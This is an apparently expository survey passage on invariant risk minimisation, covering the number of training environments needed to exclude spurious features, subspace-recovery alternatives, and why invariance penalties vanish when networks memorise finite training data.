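Suppose the labels are balanced, every feature has variance 1, and the one invariant feature has mean 1. There are also two spurious features, whose means are $\mu_1 = (2, 1)$ in the first training environment and $\mu_2 = (1, 2)$ in the second. Neither spurious feature would satisfy the constraint alone, because its best weight is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other.

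Projecting the spurious features onto the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives a feature with mean $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$ and variance 1 in both environments, so its best weight is about 4.24 in both. The projection therefore satisfies the IRM constraint just as $z_c$ does.

A classifier that uses $z_c$ together with the projection puts weight 2 on the invariant feature and 3 on each spurious feature. The two environments mirror each other, so ERM finds this same classifier. It already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM gives the same solution as ERM.

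| Predictor | Error in both training environments (%) | Error when the spurious means reverse (%) | Error in an environment with mean (2, −1) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Projection alone | 1.7 | 98.3 | 24.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 93.2 | 14.3 |

Training on a third environment with mean $(2,-1)$ shows that the projection is not invariant. The projection's mean is only about 0.71 in this environment, so its best weight falls from 4.24 to 1.41. No other direction can replace it, because a direction with the same mean in all three environments would have to be orthogonal to the differences between their mean vectors. These differences include $(1,-1)$ and $(0,2)$, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to both.

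Risk extrapolation (REx), a related method that penalises differences in risk between environments, also fails on this example. The classifier that uses both features has the same risk in the two training environments, so REx does not penalise it. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the spurious variances are equal and $E \le d_e$.

### The threshold for linear representations

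Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues extends the example to any number of features. A linear representation outputs $Az_c + Bz_e$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$, and it ignores the spurious features when $B = 0$.

- If $E > d_e$ and the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier has $B = 0$.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation with $B \ne 0$ satisfies the constraint. It also has a strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, whether one measures logistic loss or error.

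The proof for too few environments constructs the bad representation directly. It looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 and a number $\tilde\mu$ such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

Apart from the scaling of $p$, these are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists when the means are linearly independent. The projection $p^\top z_e$ then has mean $\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best weight on it is $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment, even though its distribution may vary. Using the projection alongside $z_c$ adds information about the label, which lowers the risk.

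For the other half of the theorem, suppose one weight vector $\hat\beta$ is optimal in every environment. It must satisfy

$$(\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top)\,\hat\beta = 2A\mu_c + 2B\mu_e$$

in each of them. If the spurious variances are equal, subtracting the equation for environment $b$ from the one for environment $a$ leaves $B(\mu_a - \mu_b) = 0$. With $d_e + 1$ means in general position, the differences between them span every spurious direction, so $B$ must be zero.

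If the variances differ, $d_e + 1$ environments may not be enough. One of the theorem's non-degeneracy conditions applies to environments whose mean is a linear combination of the other means. Each such environment has a ratio, calculated from the coefficients and variances, and at least two of these ratios must differ. With exactly $d_e + 1$ environments, only one linear relation connects the means, so the ratios are all equal and the condition fails.

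A small example shows that the conclusion can fail too. Let the invariant feature have mean 1 and variance 1 in both environments, and let a single spurious feature have mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The mixed feature $2.414\,z_c + z_e$ then has mean 3.414 and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 4.414 and variance 8.828 in the second. Its best weight is 1 in both, so it satisfies the constraint, and its error is lower than that of $z_c$ alone. A third environment removes this solution unless the spurious feature's mean there equals half its variance plus one half. In general, $d_e + 2$ environments suffice when the variances differ, apart from such coincidences.

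Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the invariant features, and 99.8% with the spurious features as long as their correlations held. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed in the same way when the correlations reversed. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that an optimiser can miss. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to ERM's solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

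### The count in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a sufficient number of environments, for linear regression, in Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper. In their model the label is a linear function of some hidden invariant variables plus noise, and the learner observes a linear mixture of these variables and spurious ones. Suppose a representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of a $d$-dimensional input, satisfies the constraint in at least

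$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments. If those environments are in "linear general position", which roughly means that none of them is redundant, the predictor is invariant across all environments.

The two counts can be close or very far apart. If the learner directly observes 10 invariant and 90 spurious features, Theorem 9 requires $100 - 10 + 10 = 100$ environments for a representation that keeps the 10 invariant directions. The threshold in the Gaussian model is just over 90. But if the same 100 features produce an image with 10,000 pixels, Theorem 9 requires 10,990 environments, while the Gaussian threshold does not change because it depends only on the number of spurious features.

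Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that Theorem 9 assumes a representation of a given rank, although nothing in IRM's objective controls the rank. They add that the theorem gives no lower bound, so it does not show what happens with fewer environments. The 2019 paper calls the theorem pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments. The Gaussian lower bound shows that two are not always enough for linear representations, since they allow a false solution once there are two spurious features with linearly independent means.

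### Predictors that use only spurious features

A false solution that added only a trace of spurious information to $z_c$ would do little harm. Theorem 5.3 shows that the damage can be complete. When $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, a predictor built on the projection $p^\top z_e$ alone satisfies the constraint. It has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

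$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ge \left|\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The first inequality means that the projection has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the invariant features. The second always holds when the labels are balanced. In the example with two environments, the two signal-to-noise ratios are 2.12 and 1.

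How often a projection beats the invariant features depends on how the environments' means are arranged. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated environments whose means were scattered widely around a common centre. With a spurious variance of 1, the projection's signal-to-noise ratio was close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$. They compared it with $\sqrt{d_c}$, a typical ratio for the invariant features if each contributes about as much as the noise. The projection then has the higher ratio until $E$ reaches about $d_e - d_c$, or about 90 environments with 100 spurious and 10 invariant features.

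### Nonlinear representations

Each environment further constrains a linear representation. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show the same for nonlinear ones, but could not find a suitable condition on the environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues explain the difficulty in Theorem 6.1 by constructing a predictor that has a tiny penalty but still depends on spurious features. The construction is easiest to follow when all spurious variances are 1.

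Each training mean $\mu_e$ has a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around it, with $\epsilon > 1$, and so does $-\mu_e$, where the examples with label $-1$ cluster. If an example's spurious features fall inside any of these balls, the representation keeps $z_c$ and replaces $z_e$ with zeros. Otherwise it keeps both. The classifier on top always uses ERM's weights, so the whole predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and ERM's predictor outside them.

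Almost all the training data lie inside. The squared distance from an example to its own mean is a sum of $d_e$ squared noise terms that average 1 each, so it is usually close to $d_e$ and rarely as large as $\epsilon d_e$. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\,\min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right).$$

For $\epsilon = 2$ this equals $e^{-d_e/8}$, which is about 0.29 when $d_e = 10$, $4 \times 10^{-6}$ when $d_e = 100$ and $5 \times 10^{-55}$ when $d_e = 1000$. The first value is no real restriction. The invariance penalty is at most on the order of $p_\epsilon^2$ times a factor that grows with $d_e$ and the squared length of the means. Rosenfeld and colleagues take the gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights, but the scalar gradient in IRMv1 is a weighted sum of the same entries, so it is also tiny.

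If the mean of a new environment is at distance $\Delta$ from a training mean, the new examples lie at a squared distance of about $d_e + \Delta^2$ from that training mean. With $\epsilon = 2$ the ball's squared radius is $2d_e$, so most of the new examples fall outside once $\Delta^2$ is well above $d_e$. The theorem uses a stricter condition, that the new mean $\mu_{E+1}$ is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the new examples. With 10 training environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005.

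The worst case is a new environment that is far from the training environments and reverses their correlations. If ERM's weights on the spurious features suit every training environment reasonably well and the reversal is strong enough, the predictor's error exceeds $0.975 - q$. An exact mirror image of one training environment would not cause this failure, because its examples would fall inside the balls around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, where the predictor ignores spurious features.

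Theorem 6.1 proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it will often score better than the invariant predictor on IRM's penalised objective, because its reduction in risk can outweigh its penalty. But that reduction comes only from examples outside the balls. At $d_e = 100$ these are at most about four in a million, so a training set of ordinary size would probably contain none. Little in the training loss would then push gradient descent towards a representation that switches abruptly at the edge of a ball.

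The theorem implies that low risk and a near-zero penalty in the training environments do not guarantee that a flexible predictor will generalise far from them, even with unlimited data. IRM's success on Colored MNIST does not contradict this, because the test images contain the same digits and colours as the training images, in different proportions. The training environments would have to cover roughly the whole range of spurious features to rule out this failure, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do just as well in that case.

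### Recovering the invariant subspace

The linear lower bound applies to IRM's objective, but not to every method. In the Gaussian model, the invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Their distribution within each class also stays the same, and other methods can use this.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two such methods for the linear model. The first, ISR-Mean, computes the average input among positive examples in each environment. These averages differ only because the spurious means differ. ISR-Mean uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages vary. It then projects the data onto the remaining $d_c$ directions and trains an ordinary classifier on the projected data.

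ISR-Mean recovers the optimal invariant predictor with $d_e + 1$ environments in general position. This is no fewer than IRM needs, but ISR-Mean avoids IRM's non-convex optimisation and needs no condition on the variances. In the example where IRM accepts the mixed feature $2.414\,z_c + z_e$, the class averages in the two environments are $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. These differ only in the spurious coordinate, so ISR-Mean removes it.

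The second method, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, however many spurious features there are. It subtracts one environment's covariance matrix for the positive class from the other's. The contribution of the invariant features cancels, leaving

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

where $B$ is now the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the input. The directions in which this difference is zero are the invariant ones.

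This saving depends on the assumption that all the spurious features in an environment share one variance, and that this variance changes between environments. A single comparison then reveals every spurious direction. If the variances are equal across environments, as in the example with means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the difference is zero and ISR-Cov finds no spurious directions. If the variance changed for only half of the spurious features, ISR-Cov could not distinguish the other half from invariant features.

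Both methods also rely on the invariant features having the same distribution within each class across environments. Invariant features don't always have this property, as $X_1$ in the regression example shows.

In simulations with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant rule when there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two or more environments when the variances differed. Wang and colleagues then used the methods to replace the last layer of trained networks. Their 2022 results for networks first trained with ERM are percentage accuracies on the worst-performing combination of label and spurious attribute.

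| Dataset | Spurious attribute | ERM | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water background | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | negation words | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |

The gains are substantial, though ISR-Cov lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%. These results do not test the environment counts. Each dataset has just two environments, so the averages for a class differ along a single line and ISR-Mean can identify only one spurious direction. Because the environments are defined by the spurious attribute, that direction is unusually likely to be the one that matters.

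More classes can reduce the number of environments needed, because each environment then supplies several class averages. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about $d_e/k + 1$ environments are enough for $k$ classes. With 100 spurious features and 10 classes, that is about 11. Their version for regression still needs $d_e + 1$.

### Matching covariances in rounds

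A single shared variance is a strong assumption, and Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, replace it with a more flexible one. In their model, the covariance matrix of the spurious features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one:

$$\Sigma^e = \bar\Sigma^e + G_eG_e^\top,$$

where the entries of $G_e$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An adversary may choose $\bar\Sigma^e$, within a limit on its size, but the random part makes it very unlikely that many environments agree along the same spurious direction.

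The method, iterative feature matching, divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It finds the largest set of directions in which the covariance within each class is the same across the group and discards the rest of the input. The invariant directions are kept in every round because their covariance never changes. A spurious direction may match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of rounds grows with $\log d_e$.

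Chen and colleagues give the total number of environments as $O(\log d_e)$, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious features. But their lemmas let both the number of rounds and the number of environments per round grow logarithmically, so the total is closer to $(\log d_e)^2$. Both figures are far below $d_e$ when $d_e$ is large.

The random covariances do not help IRM itself. Each environment's constraint on a spurious feature again defines an ellipsoid through the origin. Chen and colleagues prove that when $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, the ellipsoids almost always also meet at a point other than the origin. That point gives a purely spurious feature that satisfies every environment's constraint.

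In simulations with three invariant and 32 spurious features and between 3 and 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. The full method was unsuitable for images of digits with an added row of spurious noise, because its matching stage does not use the labels and would not extract features that help predict them. Chen and colleagues instead tested variants of CORAL, an older matching method, and found that matching features at several layers of the network improved the results.

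The guarantee assumes unlimited data, linear mixing and a known number of invariant dimensions. The paper also mentions an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same random-covariance assumption, but describes it as extremely brittle and too dependent on the model to extend to other settings.

### Diversity and computation

Recent work puts less weight on the bare number of environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how well the environments cover the spurious directions. When the label shifts the spurious means, as in the Gaussian model, they use the matrix

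$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. For the means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, this eigenvalue is zero and the direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the projection on which IRM fails. Adding the mean $(2,-1)$ raises the eigenvalue to about 0.79. Adding $(1.6, 1.5)$ instead also gives three environments, but raises it to only about 0.01. The projection's mean is 2.19 in that environment and 2.12 in the first two, a difference that could easily go undetected in a modest sample.

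Under a condition that keeps the smallest eigenvalue large enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions, $d$ the total number of dimensions and $\gamma$ a measure of how far the environments shift the spurious features. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. But the differences between $E$ means span at most $E - 1$ dimensions, so the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero until $E$ reaches $d_e + 1$. In this model, diversity is a further requirement on top of the count.

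As a rough practical diagnostic, they suggest computing the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then taking the median of those ranges over all features. A low median suggests that the environments may be too similar for any invariance method to work well.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, count environments for a different goal. They assume that nature draws environments at random from a fixed distribution, and ask how many are needed to find a classifier whose error stays below a threshold, such as 30%, in nearly all new draws. Up to logarithmic factors, this number is the size of the largest set of environments that the available classifiers can split in every possible way, meaning that for every subset, some classifier has clearly acceptable error on that subset and unacceptable error on the rest.

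For a class of classifiers with VC dimension $D$, a standard measure of capacity, the size is at most of order $D\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the gap between acceptable and unacceptable error. Linear classifiers on $n$ features have VC dimension $n + 1$, so the worst-case count again grows with the number of features, though it can be much smaller when the environments are alike. But the classifier may still use spurious features that work in most environments from the same distribution, and the guarantee does not cover a reversal that this distribution almost never produces.

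Even with enough environments, finding an invariant solution may be computationally hard. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even when the relationships are linear, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P equals NP. Subspace recovery runs efficiently because its assumptions exclude the hard cases.

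Zhou and colleagues construct cases with two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can. Their proof assumes that a certain problem of finding a sparse predictive direction is hard, and they do not claim to derive this from better-known assumptions. The two environments differ only in one added spurious coordinate, which is easy to detect. The hard part is finding the single predictive direction among many others that are equally invariant but carry no information about the label.

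## Why the penalty vanishes once the training data are fitted

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment when they calculate how many are needed. In practice, training computes both the loss and the invariance penalty on a finite sample, and a large model can fit every example in that sample, including the mislabelled ones. The penalty is then zero or close to zero, no matter which features the model uses.

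### The penalty on a sample

Suppose environment $e$ supplies $n_e$ training examples and the loss is squared error. Multiplying the outputs of a predictor $f$ by a number $w$ gives an average loss of

$$\hat R^e(w f) = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i \big(w f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

IRMv1 penalises the square of this function's derivative at $w = 1$, which is

$$g_e = \frac{2}{n_e}\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, f(x_i).$$

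Each term is a residual (the prediction minus the label) times the prediction. While the model still makes errors, $g_e = 0$ means that no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the errors in that environment. If the model interpolates the data, every residual is zero, and so is every term. Shuffling the examples between environments at random would then leave the penalty at zero, so it no longer carries information about how the environments differ.

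The penalty is already small when the fit is nearly exact. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g_e^2$ is at most four times the product of the mean squared residual and the mean squared prediction. With labels of $\pm 1$ and a mean squared residual of 0.01, the penalty cannot exceed about 0.05.

For the logistic loss, let $m_i$ be the margin on example $i$. The loss after rescaling is $\ln(1 + e^{-w m_i})$, and the derivative of the average at $w = 1$ is

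$$g_e = -\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}.$$

Correctly classified examples add positive terms to this sum, and misclassified examples add negative ones. When an environment has both, the terms can cancel at a scale that depends on how reliable the features are in that environment. When every margin is positive, the terms cannot cancel, but each shrinks almost exponentially as its margin grows. The table gives the values for one environment in which all margins are equal.

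| Margin $m$ | Average loss | Penalty $g_e^2$ | Penalty times 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.072 | 723 |
| 1.28 | 0.245 | 0.0775 | 775 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.057 | 568 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

The penalty peaks at a margin of about 1.28, and at larger margins it falls along with the loss. Any rule that separates the training data has only positive margins, so scaling up its weights can make both the loss and the penalty arbitrarily small. Doubling the weights, for example, moves a margin from the row for $m = 5$ to the row for $m = 10$.

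For example, on Colored MNIST, a network that reads only colour and outputs log-odds of $\pm 1.7$ has a penalty of about 0.006 in the first training environment and 0.009 in the second, because 1.7 is too confident for the first and too cautious for the second. If the network also memorises the training images whose colour does not match the label, so that every margin is 10, its penalty drops to 0.0000002 in each environment, although it still uses colour to classify new images.

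With unlimited data, label noise can prevent any rule from reaching zero error. But a flexible network can still reach zero error on a finite training sample by memorising all the labels, including the flipped ones.

### Why a larger penalty weight does not help

When a model fits the training data exactly under squared error, the penalty is zero, whatever its weight $\lambda$. Under the logistic loss the penalty is never exactly zero, but a small increase in the margins offsets a large increase in $\lambda$. For example, raising all the margins from 5 to about 10.3 offsets a 10,000-fold increase in $\lambda$.

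Even with a heavy penalty, the training objective can favour memorisation. On Colored MNIST, the best rule based on the digit has an average logistic loss of about 0.56, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A network that has fitted every label with large margins has almost no loss and almost no penalty. For any value of $\lambda$, large enough margins therefore make its total objective lower than that of the invariant rule.

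The row for $m = 0$ describes the null predictor, whose penalty is also zero. With equal margins and $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the sum of loss and weighted penalty has a local minimum at a margin of about 0.0001. Gradient descent that starts with outputs near zero can get stuck there, which is one reason to train without the penalty at first and add it later.

### Fitting the sample from spurious features alone

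In a linear model, the number of spurious features decides whether they can fit the sample by themselves. Let there be $n$ training examples in all the environments together, and let $Z$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows contain their $d_e$ spurious features. If $d_e \ge n$ and the rows are in general position, which here means that none is a linear combination of the others, the equation

$$Zv = t$$

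has a solution $v$ for every list of targets $t$. Setting $t$ equal to the labels gives zero squared error. Setting it to 10 times the labels, for labels of plus and minus 1, gives every example a margin of 10. In both cases the rule puts no weight on the invariant features and still passes the invariance test.

For example, suppose one environment contains a single photograph of a cow, with label $+1$ and background features $(2, 1)$, and the other contains a single photograph of a camel, with label $-1$ and background features $(1, 3)$. The weights $(0.8, -0.6)$ give the cow a score of 1 and the camel a score of $-1$, so the squared error and its penalty are zero in both environments. A new cow photographed against the camel's background also scores $-1$ and is misclassified as a camel.

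The equation has a solution even if the labels are random, so the spurious features do not need to be correlated with the labels. Adding environments does not help while the total number of examples is at most $d_e$. A linear model then also has too few environments by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, because there cannot be more environments than examples. A neural network does not need as many spurious features as examples, because it can memorise an image from any combination of pixels unique to that image. It can therefore reach a near-zero penalty on a sample even when there are more environments than spurious features.

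### When IRM reduces to ERM

Lin, Dong and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022). They assume finitely many training examples, a non-negative loss, and a model with enough capacity to bring the loss to zero in every training environment. Their Proposition 1 states that the solutions to the original IRM problem are exactly the models that reach zero loss in every training environment, whichever features they use.

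Suppose a model has zero loss in every training environment. No classifier can have a loss below zero, so the model's classifier is optimal in every environment and satisfies the IRM constraint. The sum of its losses is also zero, the lowest possible value, so the model is a solution to IRM. Any model with a positive loss in at least one environment has a higher sum and is not a solution. ERM has the same set of solutions, and in this sense IRM reduces to ERM.

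The same holds for IRMv1 when the loss is differentiable. If a zero-loss model had a non-zero gradient, a small step against the gradient would make the loss negative, which is impossible. The logistic loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinite margins, so the proposition does not apply to it exactly, but the table shows how quickly it comes close.

Lin and colleagues extend the result to two other invariance penalties. The variance form of risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises the variance of the risks across environments. If all the risks are zero, their variance is zero, and if every risk is at most $\epsilon$, the variance is at most $\epsilon^2$. InvRat compares the loss of the shared classifier with that of a classifier trained for each environment. Both losses are zero for a model that has fitted the data, so their difference is zero too.

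Variance penalties remain in use. For example, in *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat views, basket additions and purchases as separate environments in a recommender system. They approximate IRM by penalising the variance of the training losses, a method they prefer to IRMv1 for its stability. Whether this penalty still has any effect late in training depends on how closely the model fits each kind of behaviour.

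Proposition 1 describes the set of solutions but does not establish which one a training algorithm reaches. A zero-loss model might rely mostly on invariant features and memorise only a few exceptions, but the IRM objective does not favour it over other zero-loss models. An impossibility theorem for interpolating rules also shows that in some high-dimensional problems, no rule that fits every example with a substantial normalised margin can be invariant.

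### Less data and larger networks

To observe the effect during training, Lin and colleagues trained ordinary ERM networks on Colored MNIST and computed invariance penalties without including them in the training objective. They also swapped the colour of each test image and counted how often the network changed its prediction. A network that ignores colour would score zero.

The V-REx penalty rose early in training, as the networks learned to use colour, then fell towards zero as they memorised the data. At that point, swapping the colour still changed 60% to 70% of the predictions. Results for the IRMv1 penalty were similar, with 70% to 80% of predictions changing. Both penalties vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

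When the researchers included the penalties in the training loss, with $\lambda = 10{,}000$, they again fell to almost zero, but swapping the colour still changed 20% to 40% of the predictions. Lin and colleagues also report that results hardly depended on $\lambda$ above about 1,000.

They then trained networks of the same size on smaller and smaller samples of Colored MNIST. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. BIRM is the method Lin and colleagues propose, and the last row is for ERM trained on images without the colour shortcut.

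| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| V-REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| BIRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| ERM without the shortcut | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

IRMv1's lead over ERM shrank from 57 points to 5. The last row shows that 5,000 images were still enough to learn the digits, so most of the decline cannot be due to a shortage of information about the invariant feature. Larger networks had a similar effect. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units reduced V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%.

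Training accuracy provides further evidence of memorisation. Colour alone predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images on average. Without weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights, IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy on 10,000 training images but 21.8% on the test images. The IRM network in the 2019 paper reached 70.8% training accuracy, too low for it to have memorised many of the flipped labels.

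Stronger regularisation stopped the memorisation but did not restore invariance. At 10 times the usual weight decay, IRMv1's training accuracy fell to 65.3% and its test accuracy rose to 49.8%. The best combination of weight decay and early stopping reached a test accuracy of 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Sparse IRM instead restricts the features that the network can use.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests a second problem with small samples. They fitted a linear model with two invariant and two spurious features, then tested it where the spurious features were much noisier. IRMv1's mean squared error rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500, while ERM's stayed between 27 and 31. A model with so few weights cannot interpolate 500 noisy examples, so interpolation does not explain the increase. A more likely cause is that a small sample gives a poor estimate of the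 penalty.

### A penalty based on many classifiers

Bayesian invariant risk minimisation (BIRM) replaces the single classifier in IRM with a posterior, which is a probability distribution over classifiers given the data. For a given representation, BIRM estimates one posterior $q$ from all the environments together and another, $q_e$, from each environment alone.

Write $L^e(w)$ for the total loss of classifier $w$ on the examples from environment $e$. BIRM then trains the representation to minimise

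$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[L^e(w)] + \lambda\sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[L^e(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_e}[L^e(w)]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets measures how much better an environment's own classifiers fit its data than the shared ones do. Lin and colleagues prove that this term tends to zero as the amount of data grows if the representation leaves out spurious features. Their proof assumes that the remaining features have the same distribution in every environment, which is stricter than invariance. For example, the stable cause $X_1$ in Arjovsky and colleagues' regression would not meet this condition, because its distribution varies between environments.

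Estimating a separate posterior for every environment at every step would be slow, so BIRM approximates both posteriors by Gaussians. It obtains the mean of $q_e$ by moving the mean of $q$ one gradient step on the data from environment $e$. It uses the same random draws for both posteriors, so most of the sampling noise cancels in the subtraction. In the simplest implementation, the classifier is a single random number with mean 1.0, whereas IRMv1 fixes it at 1.0.

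That spread may explain why memorisation does less damage. IRMv1 evaluates the loss only at $w = 1$, where large margins make it flat. If some draws of $w$ are close to zero, they shrink the margins back to the range where the loss is steep. If some are negative, they reverse every prediction, so larger margins increase the loss. Scaling up the outputs can therefore no longer remove the loss and the penalty together.

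Lin and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time, and replacing the distributions with single estimates reduced accuracy most. On 20,000 Colored MNIST images, this change lowered test accuracy from 67.0% to 57.3%. Drawing separate noise for the two posteriors lowered it to 63.9%. Estimating the posteriors properly instead of with one gradient step raised accuracy only slightly, from 67.0% to 67.3%.

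Lin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two harder datasets. ColoredObject places everyday objects on coloured backgrounds. CifarMnist joins a small photograph to a digit. The photograph determines the label, apart from noise, and the digit acts as the shortcut.

| Method | ColoredObject test accuracy (%) | CifarMnist test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.8 | 39.5 |
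| IRMv1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| InvRat | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| BIRM | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| ERM without the shortcut | 85.3 | 83.7 |

BIRM had the highest accuracy among the methods that trained with the shortcut, and it added about 10% to the training time. On CifarMnist, its accuracy was still 24 points below that of the network trained without the shortcut. IRMv1 also beat ERM by 22 and 12 points, so a deep network does not always make the penalty useless. But in all these datasets, the researchers built the shortcut themselves and made its strength differ clearly between the training environments.

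### Earlier benchmarks with deep networks

Two studies from 2020 and 2021 found little or no advantage for IRM in deep networks, but overfitting is only one possible reason. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, including large pretrained image networks fine-tuned on photographs and drawings. When they chose settings using held-out training data, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets and IRM 66.0%. Most of the difference came from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where ERM scored 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. Over the other six, ERM averaged 71.3% and IRM 71.1%.

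These figures are accuracies, so we cannot tell from them whether the penalty had vanished. On Colored MNIST, overfitting cannot be the main explanation, because IRM did well with the same data and architecture when the researchers chose its settings by test accuracy. Choosing the settings on a held-out training environment gave accuracies of only 36.3% for IRM and 34.2% for ERM, even lower than choosing them on spare training data.

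For the other datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environment changes the appearance of the images but probably not the correct label. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". If the invariant features determine the label, ERM and IRM can have the same solutions even with unlimited data.

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It moves in stages from an artificial problem to real text. The table compares ERM and IRMv1 on test examples where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

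| Data and shortcut | Measure | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial strings with an added letter | accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real sentences with an inserted marker | accuracy (%) | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Real sentences, clues in the second sentence alone | accuracy (%) | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Real sentences, words shared by the two sentences | macro F1 (%) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

(Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight.)

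The method works as intended on the artificial problem, where memorisation is also impossible. Each string has one of two letters for the first sentence, one of two for the second and one of two for the shortcut, so there are only eight different inputs. Identical inputs appear with both correct and flipped labels, so no network can fit all the labels. IRMv1's training accuracy was 75.4%, close to the 75% that a rule based on the invariant feature would reach.

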